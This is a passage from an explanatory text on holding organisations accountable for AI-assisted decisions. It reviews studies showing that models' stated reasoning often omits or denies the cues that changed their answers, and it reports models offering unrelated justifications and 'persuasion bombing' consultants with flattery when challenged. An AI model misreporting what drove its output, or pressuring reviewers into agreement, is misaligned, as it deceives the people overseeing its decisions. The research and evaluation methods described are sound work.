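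In the Workday case, applicants and employers supplied most of the evidence, and the software extracted the skills it compared. Eightfold allegedly added information from other sources. The suppliers' models did at least part of the weighting, and employers decided whether to use the results and how far to trust them. Employers made the decisions in their own names, though applicants suspect software issued some rejections. Employers could have checked a sample of low-rated applications by hand, but could not see the weights. Applicants could have spotted factual mistakes if anyone had shown them their scores.

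Workday has had to defend itself in a federal court, which has so far mainly considered whether the claims can proceed. The employers are not defendants. The two European credit agencies were taken to court specifically to explain their scores, and job applicants are asking a Californian court for something similar from Eightfold.

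## Tests of whether an AI's stated reasons match what moved its output

If an employer ranks applicants with a language model and asks it why applicant B came second, its fluent reply is weak evidence of how the ranking came about. The model writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next, and it produces its explanation the same way, starting from the question and the earlier conversation. It has no log of the calculations behind the ranking to look up, so the explanation may or may not be right.

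Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested such replies on three reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, the models almost always included Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence ruling him out, on the grounds that pseudoscientists had misused his name, into the models' reasoning. Across fifty such lists, the share of answers that included the expected item fell from over 99 per cent to between 7 and 44 per cent, depending on the model.

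The researchers next asked the three models why the item was missing. The models gave the inserted reason in 14, 35 and 71 per cent of replies. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans, the figures were 1, 5 and 18 per cent. Many of the other replies offered respectable but unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover different scientific fields.

The researchers planted these reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how often models misreport reasons that arise in ordinary use. Their strict definition also kept the figures low, because a reply counted only if it presented the inserted reason as the model's own. Still, one reply described the inserted instruction in detail, so at least that model had access to the text.

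### The hint test

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer might be a better guide than an explanation it produces afterwards. Researchers usually test it by planting a cue:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer switched to that option. Only the cue has changed, so it presumably caused the switch.
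4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the cue.

If the cue switches 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of them, the model scores 25 per cent.

The test goes back to work by Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they showed that suggested answers and patterns in the order of the options changed models' answers, although the written reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of cue on questions from two exam-style benchmarks. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues it had followed 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model's reasoning denied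 that the question contained a hint, while its answer followed one.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of cue. The cue changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 70 per cent of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 per cent.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge, another AI model, applied a broader definition. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, had earlier found 59 per cent for R1, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training.

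The choice of judge alone can greatly change the result. For the cue about the professor, one of Young's two methods gave a score of 97 per cent and the other gave 54 per cent on the same texts. The first accepted any text that contained a phrase such as "the professor believes", while the second checked whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view. A model's faithfulness score therefore means little without the details of the test.

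Differences between cues may be more useful to an organisation. The reasoning acknowledged a stolen answer key in 79 per cent of cases, the professor's opinion in 54 per cent, and a claim that the model had given the same answer before in 36 per cent. The two cues acknowledged less often are closer to what office prompts contain, such as the boss's preference and last year's decision.

The models acknowledged the cue much less often in their finished answers than in the reasoning before them. In a rougher count based on keywords, the averages were about 29 per cent for answers and 88 per cent for reasoning. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they were 0 and 93 per cent. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement, but it may be missing because the prompt told them to select one answer, and a short answer leaves out nearly everything. Either way, a manager who receives only the finished rationale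 sees the text less likely to mention the cue.

### Incomplete or false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with false reasoning. Any short account of a complicated process leaves something out, but the reasons it does include may still have contributed to the answer.

To test whether reasoning that had failed the hint test still affected the answer, researchers replaced it with three dots and let the model answer again. The answer often changed, in up to 60 per cent of cases for one small model, so the reasoning had affected it. They also paired the original question, which had no cue, with reasoning the model had written when a cue was present. This made the answer suggested by the cue more likely, so the cue had worked partly through reasoning that never mentioned it.

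Their third test was to generate the reasoning many times. With the professor cue, one model acknowledged the professor at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90 per cent of the questions. Two other small models did so for fewer than half, and for cues hidden in data tags or formatting, more attempts hardly raised the rate. This test is the weakest of the three because only 36 per cent of the acknowledgements the AI judge reported were genuine. The more attempts such a judge reads, the more likely it is to report at least one acknowledgement by mistake.

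Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a cue doesn't make the rest of the reasoning irrelevant, but this is little help to someone who has to answer for a decision. If the finance director's preference decided the fire-door contract, the auditor needs to know that above all, and a rationale that leaves it out is inadequate even if everything in it is true. The manager also receives only one rationale, not sixteen.

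### Summaries and source references

A summary often gives no reasons, but researchers can compare it with its source. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised, looking for conclusions broader than the original. One of the original studies concluded that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. An AI summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the weekly dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period, and added the claim about safety.

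Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion by the researchers' definition. When models summarised those abstracts, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries had one, as did 46 of a DeepSeek model's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. When the prompt also asked the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the number rose to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and 87 for the DeepSeek model, but fell to 24 for Claude. An organisation could easily put such an instruction in its standard prompt and count it as a safeguard.

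People also exaggerate when they summarise research, but in this study the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries of the same articles that experts had written for doctors.

The definition is strict because it counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which many readers would not notice. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better or worse. But leaving out the limits of a finding can matter in a decision. If an inspector found that the maintenance firm met its deadlines in the two buildings he visited, and the summary reads "the firm meets its deadlines", decision-makers will give the finding more weight than they should.

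Source references let a reader catch such changes if the references are right. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the references in web research reports written by 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the claim in 39 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

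These figures may be too harsh. An AI model judged whether the pages supported the claims, and the researchers, from the consultancy PwC, checked only 50 to 100 of its judgements. Their software also applied a reference at the end of a passage to every unreferenced sentence before it, including some that the reference may not have been meant to cover.

Other tests give different figures for the accuracy of references. *DeepTRACE* (2025) put it at 40 to 80 per cent across AI search and research systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark with results from 78 to 94 per cent and another in which the best system reached 65 per cent. Even at 94 per cent, a report with fifty references would contain about three inaccurate ones.

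A model may also produce a claim from its training and then attach a reference that supports it. To test for this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a number, typically a date, in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the answer still gave the original number, the model had not taken it from the passages. This happened for 1 to 16 per cent of the claims they could test, depending on the model. Four of the six models attached references to these claims about as often as to the other claims. All six were small by current standards, and the rates for large commercial models are unknown.

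### The order of the list

A model's ranking can change when only the order of the candidates changes. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten models built to pick one option from a list, presenting the same options in different orders. On difficult exam questions, the share a model got right in every order tested was between 14 and 64 per cent lower than its average accuracy.

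The effect seemed to grow with the length of the list, but the researchers also tested the longer list in more orders. When OpenAI's Decisions API chose among four possible purposes of a user's request, it kept 98 per cent of its average accuracy in the worst case, compared with 44 per cent when it chose among 151. The researchers tried 4 orders for the short list and 151 for the long one, which gave the model many more chances to fail at least once. If each order had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of failure, the extra orders alone would reduce the share of questions without any failure from 98 to 47 per cent. The result is still good evidence that order matters, but it does little to show that a longer list makes any single choice much worse.

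An option's position may have little effect in short lists. One of Young's cues moved a wrong option to the top of a list of four, which switched the answer to that option in only 186 of nearly 6,000 runs.

*Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the hiring cases. The researchers gave models 15 résumés, one of which matched the job, and moved that résumé up and down the list. A small general model did well when the matching résumé came first but was severely biased by position overall. Ordinary extra training did not remove this bias, but a model designed for the purpose gave almost the same results wherever the résumé appeared. Suppliers can therefore reduce the bias, but a good accuracy figure does not prove that they have. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found that how consistently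 a model ranks can diverge from how useful its recommendations are.

An AI's written rationale would probably cite skill and experience whichever applicant it ranked first. To find out whether the order of the applications mattered, the employer can shuffle them and run the ranking again several times. If applicants A and B are each ranked first in about half the runs, the ranking gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

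### Removing one document at a time

An organisation can use a similar method to find out which documents moved a recommendation. It removes each document in turn, reruns the model and compares the results. The influence of document *d* is the difference between two scores:

influence of *d* = score with all documents − score without *d*

In *AttriBoT* (2024), the score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its original response. Users can't see these probabilities for many commercial models, but they can run the model repeatedly and use the share of runs that reach a particular recommendation instead.

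Suppose the fire-door file has four documents: a price comparison, a survey of building managers, an email in which the finance director writes that he would like to keep the firm, and the inspection report on the skipped checks. The model recommends renewal, and its rationale cites documents 1 and 2. The university runs each version of the file 20 times, with these invented results:

| Version of the file | Runs recommending renewal | Score | Influence of the removed document |
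|---|---|---|---|
| All four documents | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | – |
| Without 1 (price comparison) | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Without 2 (survey) | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Without 3 (director's email) | 4 of 20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Without 4 (inspection report) | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Only removing the email changes the recommendation, although the rationale never mentions the email. The manager also learns that the inspection report hardly counted against the firm. Neither result proves that renewal is wrong, but she now knows to ask why the director wants to keep the firm and whether the skipped checks deserve more weight.

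The small differences in the table could easily be chance, because a model's output varies between runs and 0.05 is one run in twenty. The university would need about 700 runs of each version to detect a real drop from 0.90 to 0.85 fairly reliably. A difference of 0.70 is far too large to be chance.

The method can fail badly when documents repeat each other. If the director had sent two emails with the same message, the model would still have one of them after the university removed the other, and the score could stay at 0.90. Each email would appear to have no influence, although removing both might lower the score to 0.20. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a version of the method that attributes the response to the model's training if no document has a positive score. Two duplicate emails could lead to that attribution even if they had influenced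 the response. Removing documents in pairs would reveal the duplicates, but a file of 400 documents has 79,800 pairs.

Training also complicates these tests, since a model may produce a claim it learned in training with or without the document. Abbas and colleagues tried removing passages to tell whether a claim came from them or from training. Removing single passages scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where guessing scores 0.5.

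The number of runs grows with the number of documents. Testing each of 400 documents 20 times, and the complete file another 20 times, takes 8,020 runs. If the search passed only five passages to the model, 120 runs are enough, which most organisations could afford for an important decision. But those runs don't test any passages that the search missed.

The university also needs the original documents, the instruction and the same version of the model. Young could not be sure that the DeepSeek-R1 he tested was the same version Anthropic had tested, although the names matched. An organisation that waits until a lawsuit may no longer be able to repeat its decision.

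Changing a detail is sometimes more informative than removing a document. In the humanities grants case, Judge McMahon compared ChatGPT's answers on two similar programmes for veterans and inferred that race had made the difference. Somebody with access to the same model could have tested her inference directly by deleting the words "Chinese American" from the first description and running both versions several times with the same prompt.

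### Checking the reasons as arguments

None of these tests settles whether the university should renew the contract. The price comparison could be a good reason to renew even if the director's email moved the model's output. The manager can examine that reason as she would a colleague's argument, by checking whether the firm really is cheaper and whether the saving justifies the risk from the skipped checks. If the argument holds up and she adopts it, she can defend the decision to the auditor whatever caused the model to write it. People also find good arguments after reaching a conclusion for other reasons, and this doesn't make the arguments worse.

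For this purpose, a source is useful if it supports the claim, even if the claim didn't come from it. A reference that Abbas and colleagues would class as unused can still lead the manager to the evidence she needs. Zaman and Srivastava likewise recommend using a model's reasoning alongside other tests rather than dismissing it.

An argument can be sound on the facts it cites and still omit one that would defeat it. The manager could also ask the model for the best case against renewal, which might mention the inspection report if the search had found it. She would then have to weigh the two cases herself. All this assumes that she opens the documents, and experiments on how people respond to AI explanations give reason to doubt that.

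Some forums also examine what caused a decision. If race affected a ranking, the employer can't defend the ranking just by showing that the successful applicant was well qualified. Similarly, an official who chose an outcome first and then had ChatGPT fill in the reasons can't defend the decision just by showing that those reasons are good. In such cases a good argument can do harm by making the real cause harder to see.

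No organisation acted on the outputs in these experiments, so nobody signed a decision or had to answer to a forum for the reasoning. The researchers selected the evidence, and the models weighted it. The researchers could check the stated reasons because they had planted the cue or could rerun the model with a changed input. An approver with only the finished text can do neither, but her organisation could rerun the model if it had kept the documents and the instruction and still had access to the same version.

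## Experiments on managers and reviewers who see AI advice

An organisation that cannot tell what influenced an AI's output may still rely on a human in the loop, who reviews or approves the output before it takes effect. This assumes the reviewer will notice when the AI is wrong. Researchers test this assumption by comparing the decisions of people who receive AI recommendations with those of people who don't.

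### When a review reduces errors

Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. The reviewers catch 4 of the 10 but also overturn 5 of the 90 correct ones. The organisation ends up with 11 errors instead of 10, because 6 of the AI's errors remain and the reviewers have added 5.

The result depends on two rates. The catch rate *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewers overturn, here 40 per cent. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of correct ones that they overturn, here 5 in 90, or 5.6 per cent. If *e* is the AI's own error rate, a review reduces the number of errors when

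*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, review reduces the total number of errors only when the catch rate is more than nine times the false-alarm rate. In a set of 100 recommendations, reviewers who overturn 5 correct ones would have to catch at least 6 of the 10 errors.

The better the AI, the harder this becomes. Here are the same reviewers, with the same two rates, working with three different systems:

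| AI errors per 100 recommendations | Errors the reviewers catch | Errors they add | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 3.9 | 21.9 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

They help a lot with the worst system and do harm with the best. When only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, they would do harm even if they caught every error.

But some errors are usually worse than others. If a wrong recommendation that gets through costs £5,000 and overturning a correct one costs £1,000, the four catches in the first example save £20,000 and the five false alarms cost £5,000. At 15 minutes per recommendation and £40 an hour, the reviewers' time costs another £1,000. The review saves a net £14,000, although it leaves more errors than before.

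An organisation can make this calculation only if it has measured both rates. The Home Office never tested whether caseworkers would catch a faulty interview summary.

### People, AI and the two together

The baseline for judging reviewed decisions also matters. If the reviewers in the first example would have made 20 errors without AI, their 11 errors with it look like a success, even though the AI alone makes 10.

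In a 2024 meta-analysis of many such experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues used the stricter comparison, comparing people and AI together with whichever of the two was better alone. According to Hill's summary, the combination did not do better on average, though results varied between tasks. AI could still have helped people a great deal, but an organisation can't assume that adding a reviewer to a good system, or a system to a good reviewer, will improve results.

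A study of business forecasts has since found the same pattern with managers. According to Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026), Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan and his colleagues asked 346 experienced managers and three investors to forecast how much 30 new ventures would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best of these forecasters picked the more successful of two ventures about three times in five. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so nearly four times in five. When the researchers combined the human and AI forecasts, the result was less accurate than the AI's alone.

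Csaszar blames the inconsistency that people add, and a simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the AI's forecasts are typically off by 10 points and the managers' by 15. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts is typically off by only about 9, which is better than either alone. If the managers are typically off by 40, the average is off by about 21, which is worse than the AI alone. A plain average stops helping once the managers' typical error is about 1.7 times the AI's, though giving the managers less weight could avoid the loss.

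The managers did not review the AI's forecasts, though Tech Times presents the result as evidence against having a human in the loop. A manager who reads a forecast can correct the one point she knows is wrong and leave the rest, which averaging can't do, but she can also make a good forecast worse. The study measures neither effect, and money raised on Kickstarter is only a rough sign of whether a business will succeed.

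AI alone has also scored higher than people at reviewing academic papers. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared AI reviews with those written for their own paid review service. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that three former journal editors preferred the AI review in 87 per cent of cases. The editors looked at only ten pairs of reviews, and the study has not been peer reviewed. Still, an approver who assumes her judgement beats the system's may be wrong, in which case the arithmetic above means she must choose her interventions carefully.

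### Screening proposals with and without explanations

If an AI explains why it recommends rejecting a proposal, the explanation ought to help a reviewer decide whether to agree, because she can look for a flaw in it and overturn the recommendation if she finds one. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested whether this happens in practice.

They worked with MIT Solve, an organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs competitions for social entrepreneurs. In spring 2024, 228 people screened 48 real proposals from a competition on global health, deciding whether each should go through to the next round. GPT-4 had already assessed every proposal against MIT Solve's five criteria and written about 200 words of reasons on each criterion. The researchers randomly gave each evaluator two of three conditions:

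- no AI advice;
- the AI's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, without reasons;
- the recommendation and the reasons.

Evaluators could read the full proposal in every condition, but a timer counted down two and a half minutes for each one.

The 228 participants comprised 72 staff, judges or other affiliates of MIT Solve, 113 business undergraduates, and 43 people from a leadership programme for students and recent graduates. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, wrongly describes them all as experienced evaluators.

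The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the AI's recommendation. In the first column, people had not seen the recommendation, so the figures show how often they would have agreed with it anyway.

| | No AI advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54 | 73 | 75 |
| AI recommended passing | 78 | 88 | 88 |
| AI recommended failing on a factual criterion | 59 | 82 | 79 |
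| AI recommended failing on a matter of judgement | 24 | 44 | 56 |

Seeing GPT-4's recommendation raised evaluators' overall agreement with it by 19 percentage points, and seeing its reasons as well added only two more. The reasons made no significant difference on factual criteria, such as whether the team had at least a prototype. They had the most influence when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a matter of judgement, such as whether it deserved an outside reviewer's time. In those cases they raised agreement by 12 points, although evaluators were least able to check them.

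The experts, who were MIT Solve staff and affiliates, followed the AI's recommendations to reject about as readily as the students did. When the AI recommended passing, however, the explanations mainly influenced the students.

Greater agreement with the AI is good if the AI is right, so the researchers also compared the decisions with experts' assessments of the proposals. Their conclusions differ between versions of the work. In the first paper, evaluators who saw only recommendations selected better proposals than either of the other groups. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both groups with AI did better than the group without it, and explanations added no further improvement. Wright quotes the 2026 version as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions, while recommendations with explanations did not. In all three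 versions, the explanations did not improve decisions, but it is less certain that they cancelled the benefit of the recommendations.

The 2026 version also reports that the explanations substantially increased false negatives, meaning proposals that evaluators rejected but the experts would have let through. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that the expert panel had four members and that the explanations reduced the opposite error of letting weak proposals through. Neither Wright nor Okoone gives figures for these changes.

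The direction of the errors probably partly reflects how the researchers set up the AI. GPT-4 scored each proposal on each criterion, and the researchers counted anything under 75 per cent as a fail because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half the entries. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary. Under it, the AI failed 28 of the 48 proposals, whereas evaluators without AI failed about a third. Evaluators who are persuaded by an AI with such a strict threshold will reject more proposals, including good ones. With a lenient threshold, the explanations might instead have persuaded them to let weak proposals through.

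For MIT Solve, though, wrongly rejecting a proposal is probably worse than wrongly advancing one, because judges in later rounds can remove a weak proposal but don't see the rejected ones.

The explanations may have replaced the evaluators' own checking. In another report on the experiment, Lane and colleagues found that evaluators followed explanations more when these were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. A model can also write such an explanation for a wrong recommendation, since its stated reasons need not be what produced its output. The researchers also recorded mouse clicks. Among people who saw the explanations, those who clicked more were more likely to overrule a rejection on factual grounds. Checking for themselves may have made them more independent, or they may have already disagreed and clicked more to find support.

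This is one experiment with 48 proposals, and other evidence is scarce. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126 had tested on people whether the explanations worked, according to Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*. A medical study published in August 2026 is consistent with Lane and colleagues' findings. Family doctors and laypeople judged pictures of skin lesions with various kinds of AI help, and adding an explanation seemed to do more harm than good in some situations, according to Digital Health Insights (2026).

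### Reasons not to look

In an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, participants played loan officers deciding on real loans of $10,000. They saw an AI's prediction of the risk that the borrower would default. They could also see why the AI rated one applicant as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had played a part. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) reports that participants often declined to see these explanations, and did so more when their bonus depended on the loan being repaid.

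A loan officer with such a bonus has a reason to follow an accurate prediction whatever its basis. If the explanation reveals discrimination, she has to choose between her conscience and the bonus. She can avoid the choice by not reading the explanation, and can later say truthfully that she did not know about the discrimination. Michael McDonald, whose name was on the letters cancelling the humanities grants, was in a different position, because nobody had told him about ChatGPT. A forum that asks only what the approver knew would treat the two alike. To distinguish them, it would also have to ask what the approver could have seen and chose not to look at.

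Checking also becomes less rewarding as systems improve. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 99 recommendations has little reason to read the hundredth carefully. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that organisations will find careful review more expensive to motivate as AI becomes more reliable. The rare failures can still do serious damage, so staff may see little point in reviewing just when the organisation most needs them to do it.

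Recruiters can disengage from their work when software screens applicants for them. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua ran a field experiment with recruiters in 2022, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* presents it as research on the hidden cost of people disengaging when they work with AI.

A reviewer who challenges the AI may get more persuasion in return. Randazzo and colleagues observed more than 70 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to a summary by State of AI, when the consultants checked facts or pointed out inconsistencies, the model tended to produce more material supporting its original answer, including flattery and comparisons nobody had asked for. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Because of it, the model's reply is a poor test of an objection to its own recommendation. Reviewers do better to check the objection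 against the original documents or with a colleague.

### What helps, and what it costs

Several remedies reduce overreliance on AI compared with showing people a recommendation and an explanation straight away. However, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reviews earlier work and finds that these remedies often take more time and that people like them less. An organisation that introduces one should therefore expect complaints, and staff with targets to meet may look for ways around it.

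Approvers who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice have a view of their own to compare with it. In an experiment that TIME (2026) describes, people with enough time did worse if they used AI early, partly because they remembered less and stuck to the model's first framing of the problem. Those who thought about the problem first and used AI later engaged more with opposing views and gave broader answers. After the screening experiment, some of MIT Solve's staff asked to judge proposals before seeing the AI's advice. Lane and colleagues warn that this could take screeners more time and effort on every proposal.

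At the clothing company H&M, 403 employees spent half an hour developing ideas for using shop space more sustainably. Market Business News' *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership* reports that they felt the final idea was more their own if they had worked without GPT-4o for part of the time, especially at the start. But employees can feel that an idea is theirs without being able to defend it, and the study measured only that feeling and their stated willingness to promote the idea.

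An approver who forms a view before consulting a model should leave that view out of the prompt. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested four models on business scenarios in which a manager gave a flawed instruction. Some models challenged the flawed assumption, but others accepted it. If a manager tells the model that she favours renewing the fire-door contract, its agreement is weak evidence that she should renew.

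**Seeing both sides.** According to the same review of earlier work, people who check facts with an AI's help rely less on its wrong answers when it gives them the evidence for and against a claim. The researchers who ran the screening experiment also suggest testing this for recommendations. The manager deciding on the fire-door contract would have twice as much to read, and neither the case for the recommendation nor the case against it could mention an inspection report that the search had missed.

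Chan recommends that organisations train staff to review AI explanations and record their assessments, and reward them for doing so. This would address the loan officers' motive for avoiding the explanations. But AI can also write the required justification, as ChatGPT did for the humanities grants. Requiring a justification is more likely to work if approvers have to answer questions aloud, or name a document they opened and say what it added.

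**Seeing sources instead of prose.** The screening experiment comes close to testing the effect of showing sources instead of AI-written reasons, since evaluators in the second condition had the recommendation and the full proposal but no explanation. In every version of the results, they did at least as well as those who also had the explanation. An auditor or a rejected applicant may still need the AI's reasons later, so an organisation could store them and show the approver the relevant source passages first. That is easy for a proposal of a few pages, but with four hundred documents a person or a system has to choose the passages.

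**Planting errors.** To keep reviewers alert, an organisation could add deliberately wrong recommendations to the ones they check, just as airport security staff are sometimes shown fake weapons on their scanners. A researcher interviewed by the HBS AI Institute plans to test whether a small number of planted errors would work without reducing efficiency or trust too much. Planted errors would also let an organisation measure the share of errors a reviewer catches, but it would need many of them. A reviewer who catches 4 out of 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent.

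MIT Solve chose to concentrate its staff's attention. Its later screening tool, described in *Did AI Get It Right?*, sorts proposals into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review", and staff must decide the last group. This makes their work more worthwhile by raising the error rate among the cases they review, but only if the tool is unsure when it is wrong. A confident mistake goes into "Pass" or "Fail", where only a further check would find it.

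### From screeners to executives

The screening task closely resembles some office jobs, such as casework and recruitment, in which staff also handle many similar files quickly. An organisation could reasonably expect its staff to behave somewhat like the evaluators unless it has evidence to the contrary.

Executives make fewer decisions, have longer for each and can send a paper back with questions. They also know things about their organisation that aren't in the documents. Hill cautions that findings from laboratory tasks apply to executives only as a theoretical extension, and that the meta-analysis cannot predict how a particular executive team will perform.

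But some of the differences make an independent check harder. The evaluators had the full proposal, while an executive often gets a page that has already passed through a search, a model and a colleague. Researchers could also compare the evaluators' decisions with those of an expert panel. Nobody may know for years whether a merger or a maintenance contract was a mistake, and even then people may dispute the cause, so an executive has little chance to learn her own catch rate.

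It is also unclear how having to answer for a decision affects how carefully people check the AI's advice. An executive who expects questions from an auditor may read more carefully than a student working for course credit. But if the organisation judges and pays her by results, then like Chan's loan officers, she has a reason not to look too closely. The kind of accountability probably matters, because having to explain her reasons gives her a motive to examine the AI's, while a bonus for good outcomes may not.

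In the screening experiment, the applicants supplied the evidence, and GPT-4 and the evaluators weighted it. The researchers also influenced the weighting by choosing how strict the AI would be. The evaluators entered the decisions themselves and could have checked every recommendation against the proposal, though they had only two and a half minutes. They did not have to justify their reasoning to anyone, and they received the same payment or course credit whether or not they checked the AI's reasons.

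## Company directors, senior managers and the Deloitte report

Unlike the evaluators in the screening experiment, company directors may have to justify their decisions in court. Directors usually act on other people's analysis, so company law has rules about when they may rely on it. These rules assume that a person, such as a finance director or an investment banker, did the analysis. A board that approves a deal after reading an AI-written summary can't be sure the rules apply.

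### Relying on an officer or an expert

Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, so its company law matters well beyond the state. Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives directors a defence if they relied in good faith on the company's records, its officers or outside experts. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018), directors who rely on an expert must believe the advice is within the expert's professional competence, and the expert must have been chosen with reasonable care. The rule exists because directors can't be expected to verify every detail, as H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* explains. Uebler (2020), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, argues that even directors with a personal interest in a deal should be able to use the defence.

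Suppose a board is deciding whether to buy a competitor. A language model condenses the 3,000-page file to ten pages, which the finance director presents to the board. The summary leaves out a lawsuit against the competitor that later costs the company $50 million.

The directors could hardly claim the model as their expert. Section 172, a related rule on dividends that FindLaw reproduces, protects reliance on the company's records, its officers and employees, board committees and "any other person" with the right expertise, and a language model is not a person. A company could choose a model carefully and test how well it summarises, but a human expert also has a reputation to lose and can be questioned about her work.

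The contrary view is that the directors rely on the finance director, not the model. The wording of section 172 supports this because it covers reports that officers "presented", whoever wrote them. Finance directors have long presented papers that junior analysts drafted. The section also requires expertise of an "other person" but not of officers and employees, so an officer's AI summary may be easier to rely on than a consultant's.

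This is probably the better reading, but it makes the defence depend on good faith. If the directors know that the finance director read only the ten-page summary, they can't honestly believe they are getting her judgement of the file. A board could find out by asking her which documents she has read. Directors who don't ask because they would rather not know resemble the loan officers who declined to see the AI's explanations.

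A successful defence settles only who is liable. If the directors trusted the finance director, who trusted the summary, the company would bear the loss and nobody could explain why the lawsuit did not count against the deal.

### Accounts that directors must read themselves

Australian law is stricter about some documents, including annual reports. The property group Centro published annual reports for 2007 with multi-billion-dollar errors. One report omitted A$1.5 billion in short-term liabilities and US$1.75 billion in guarantees, according to Mondaq's *The Centro decision*. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), Justice Middleton found that the chief executive, the finance chief and six non-executive directors had breached their duties by failing to notice the errors.

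The directors argued that the information about the borrowings was lost in a very large pack of board papers. Clayton Utz's *What does the Centro case mean for directors?* reports Middleton's reply that a board can control how much information it receives. He held that "complexity and volume" could not excuse directors who failed to read and understand the financial statements, though they might excuse the same failure with less significant documents. Cleardocs adds that directors may rely to some extent on others to prepare the accounts but can't pass on the responsibility for approving them.

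An AI summary of the accounts therefore can't replace reading them. A director could use one to find her way around the accounts, or ask a model to look for inconsistencies, as long as she also reads and understands the accounts herself. The judgment gives directors more room to rely on a summary of a maintenance contract or a marketing plan. It is less clear how far they could rely on one for a takeover, because the file is far longer than a set of accounts and the decision may matter just as much.

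A board that has AI condense its papers is controlling its information, as Middleton suggested, but the summary may omit something the directors need. The Centro directors had the information about the borrowings in their pack. If a summary had left it out, they would have had no chance of finding it there.

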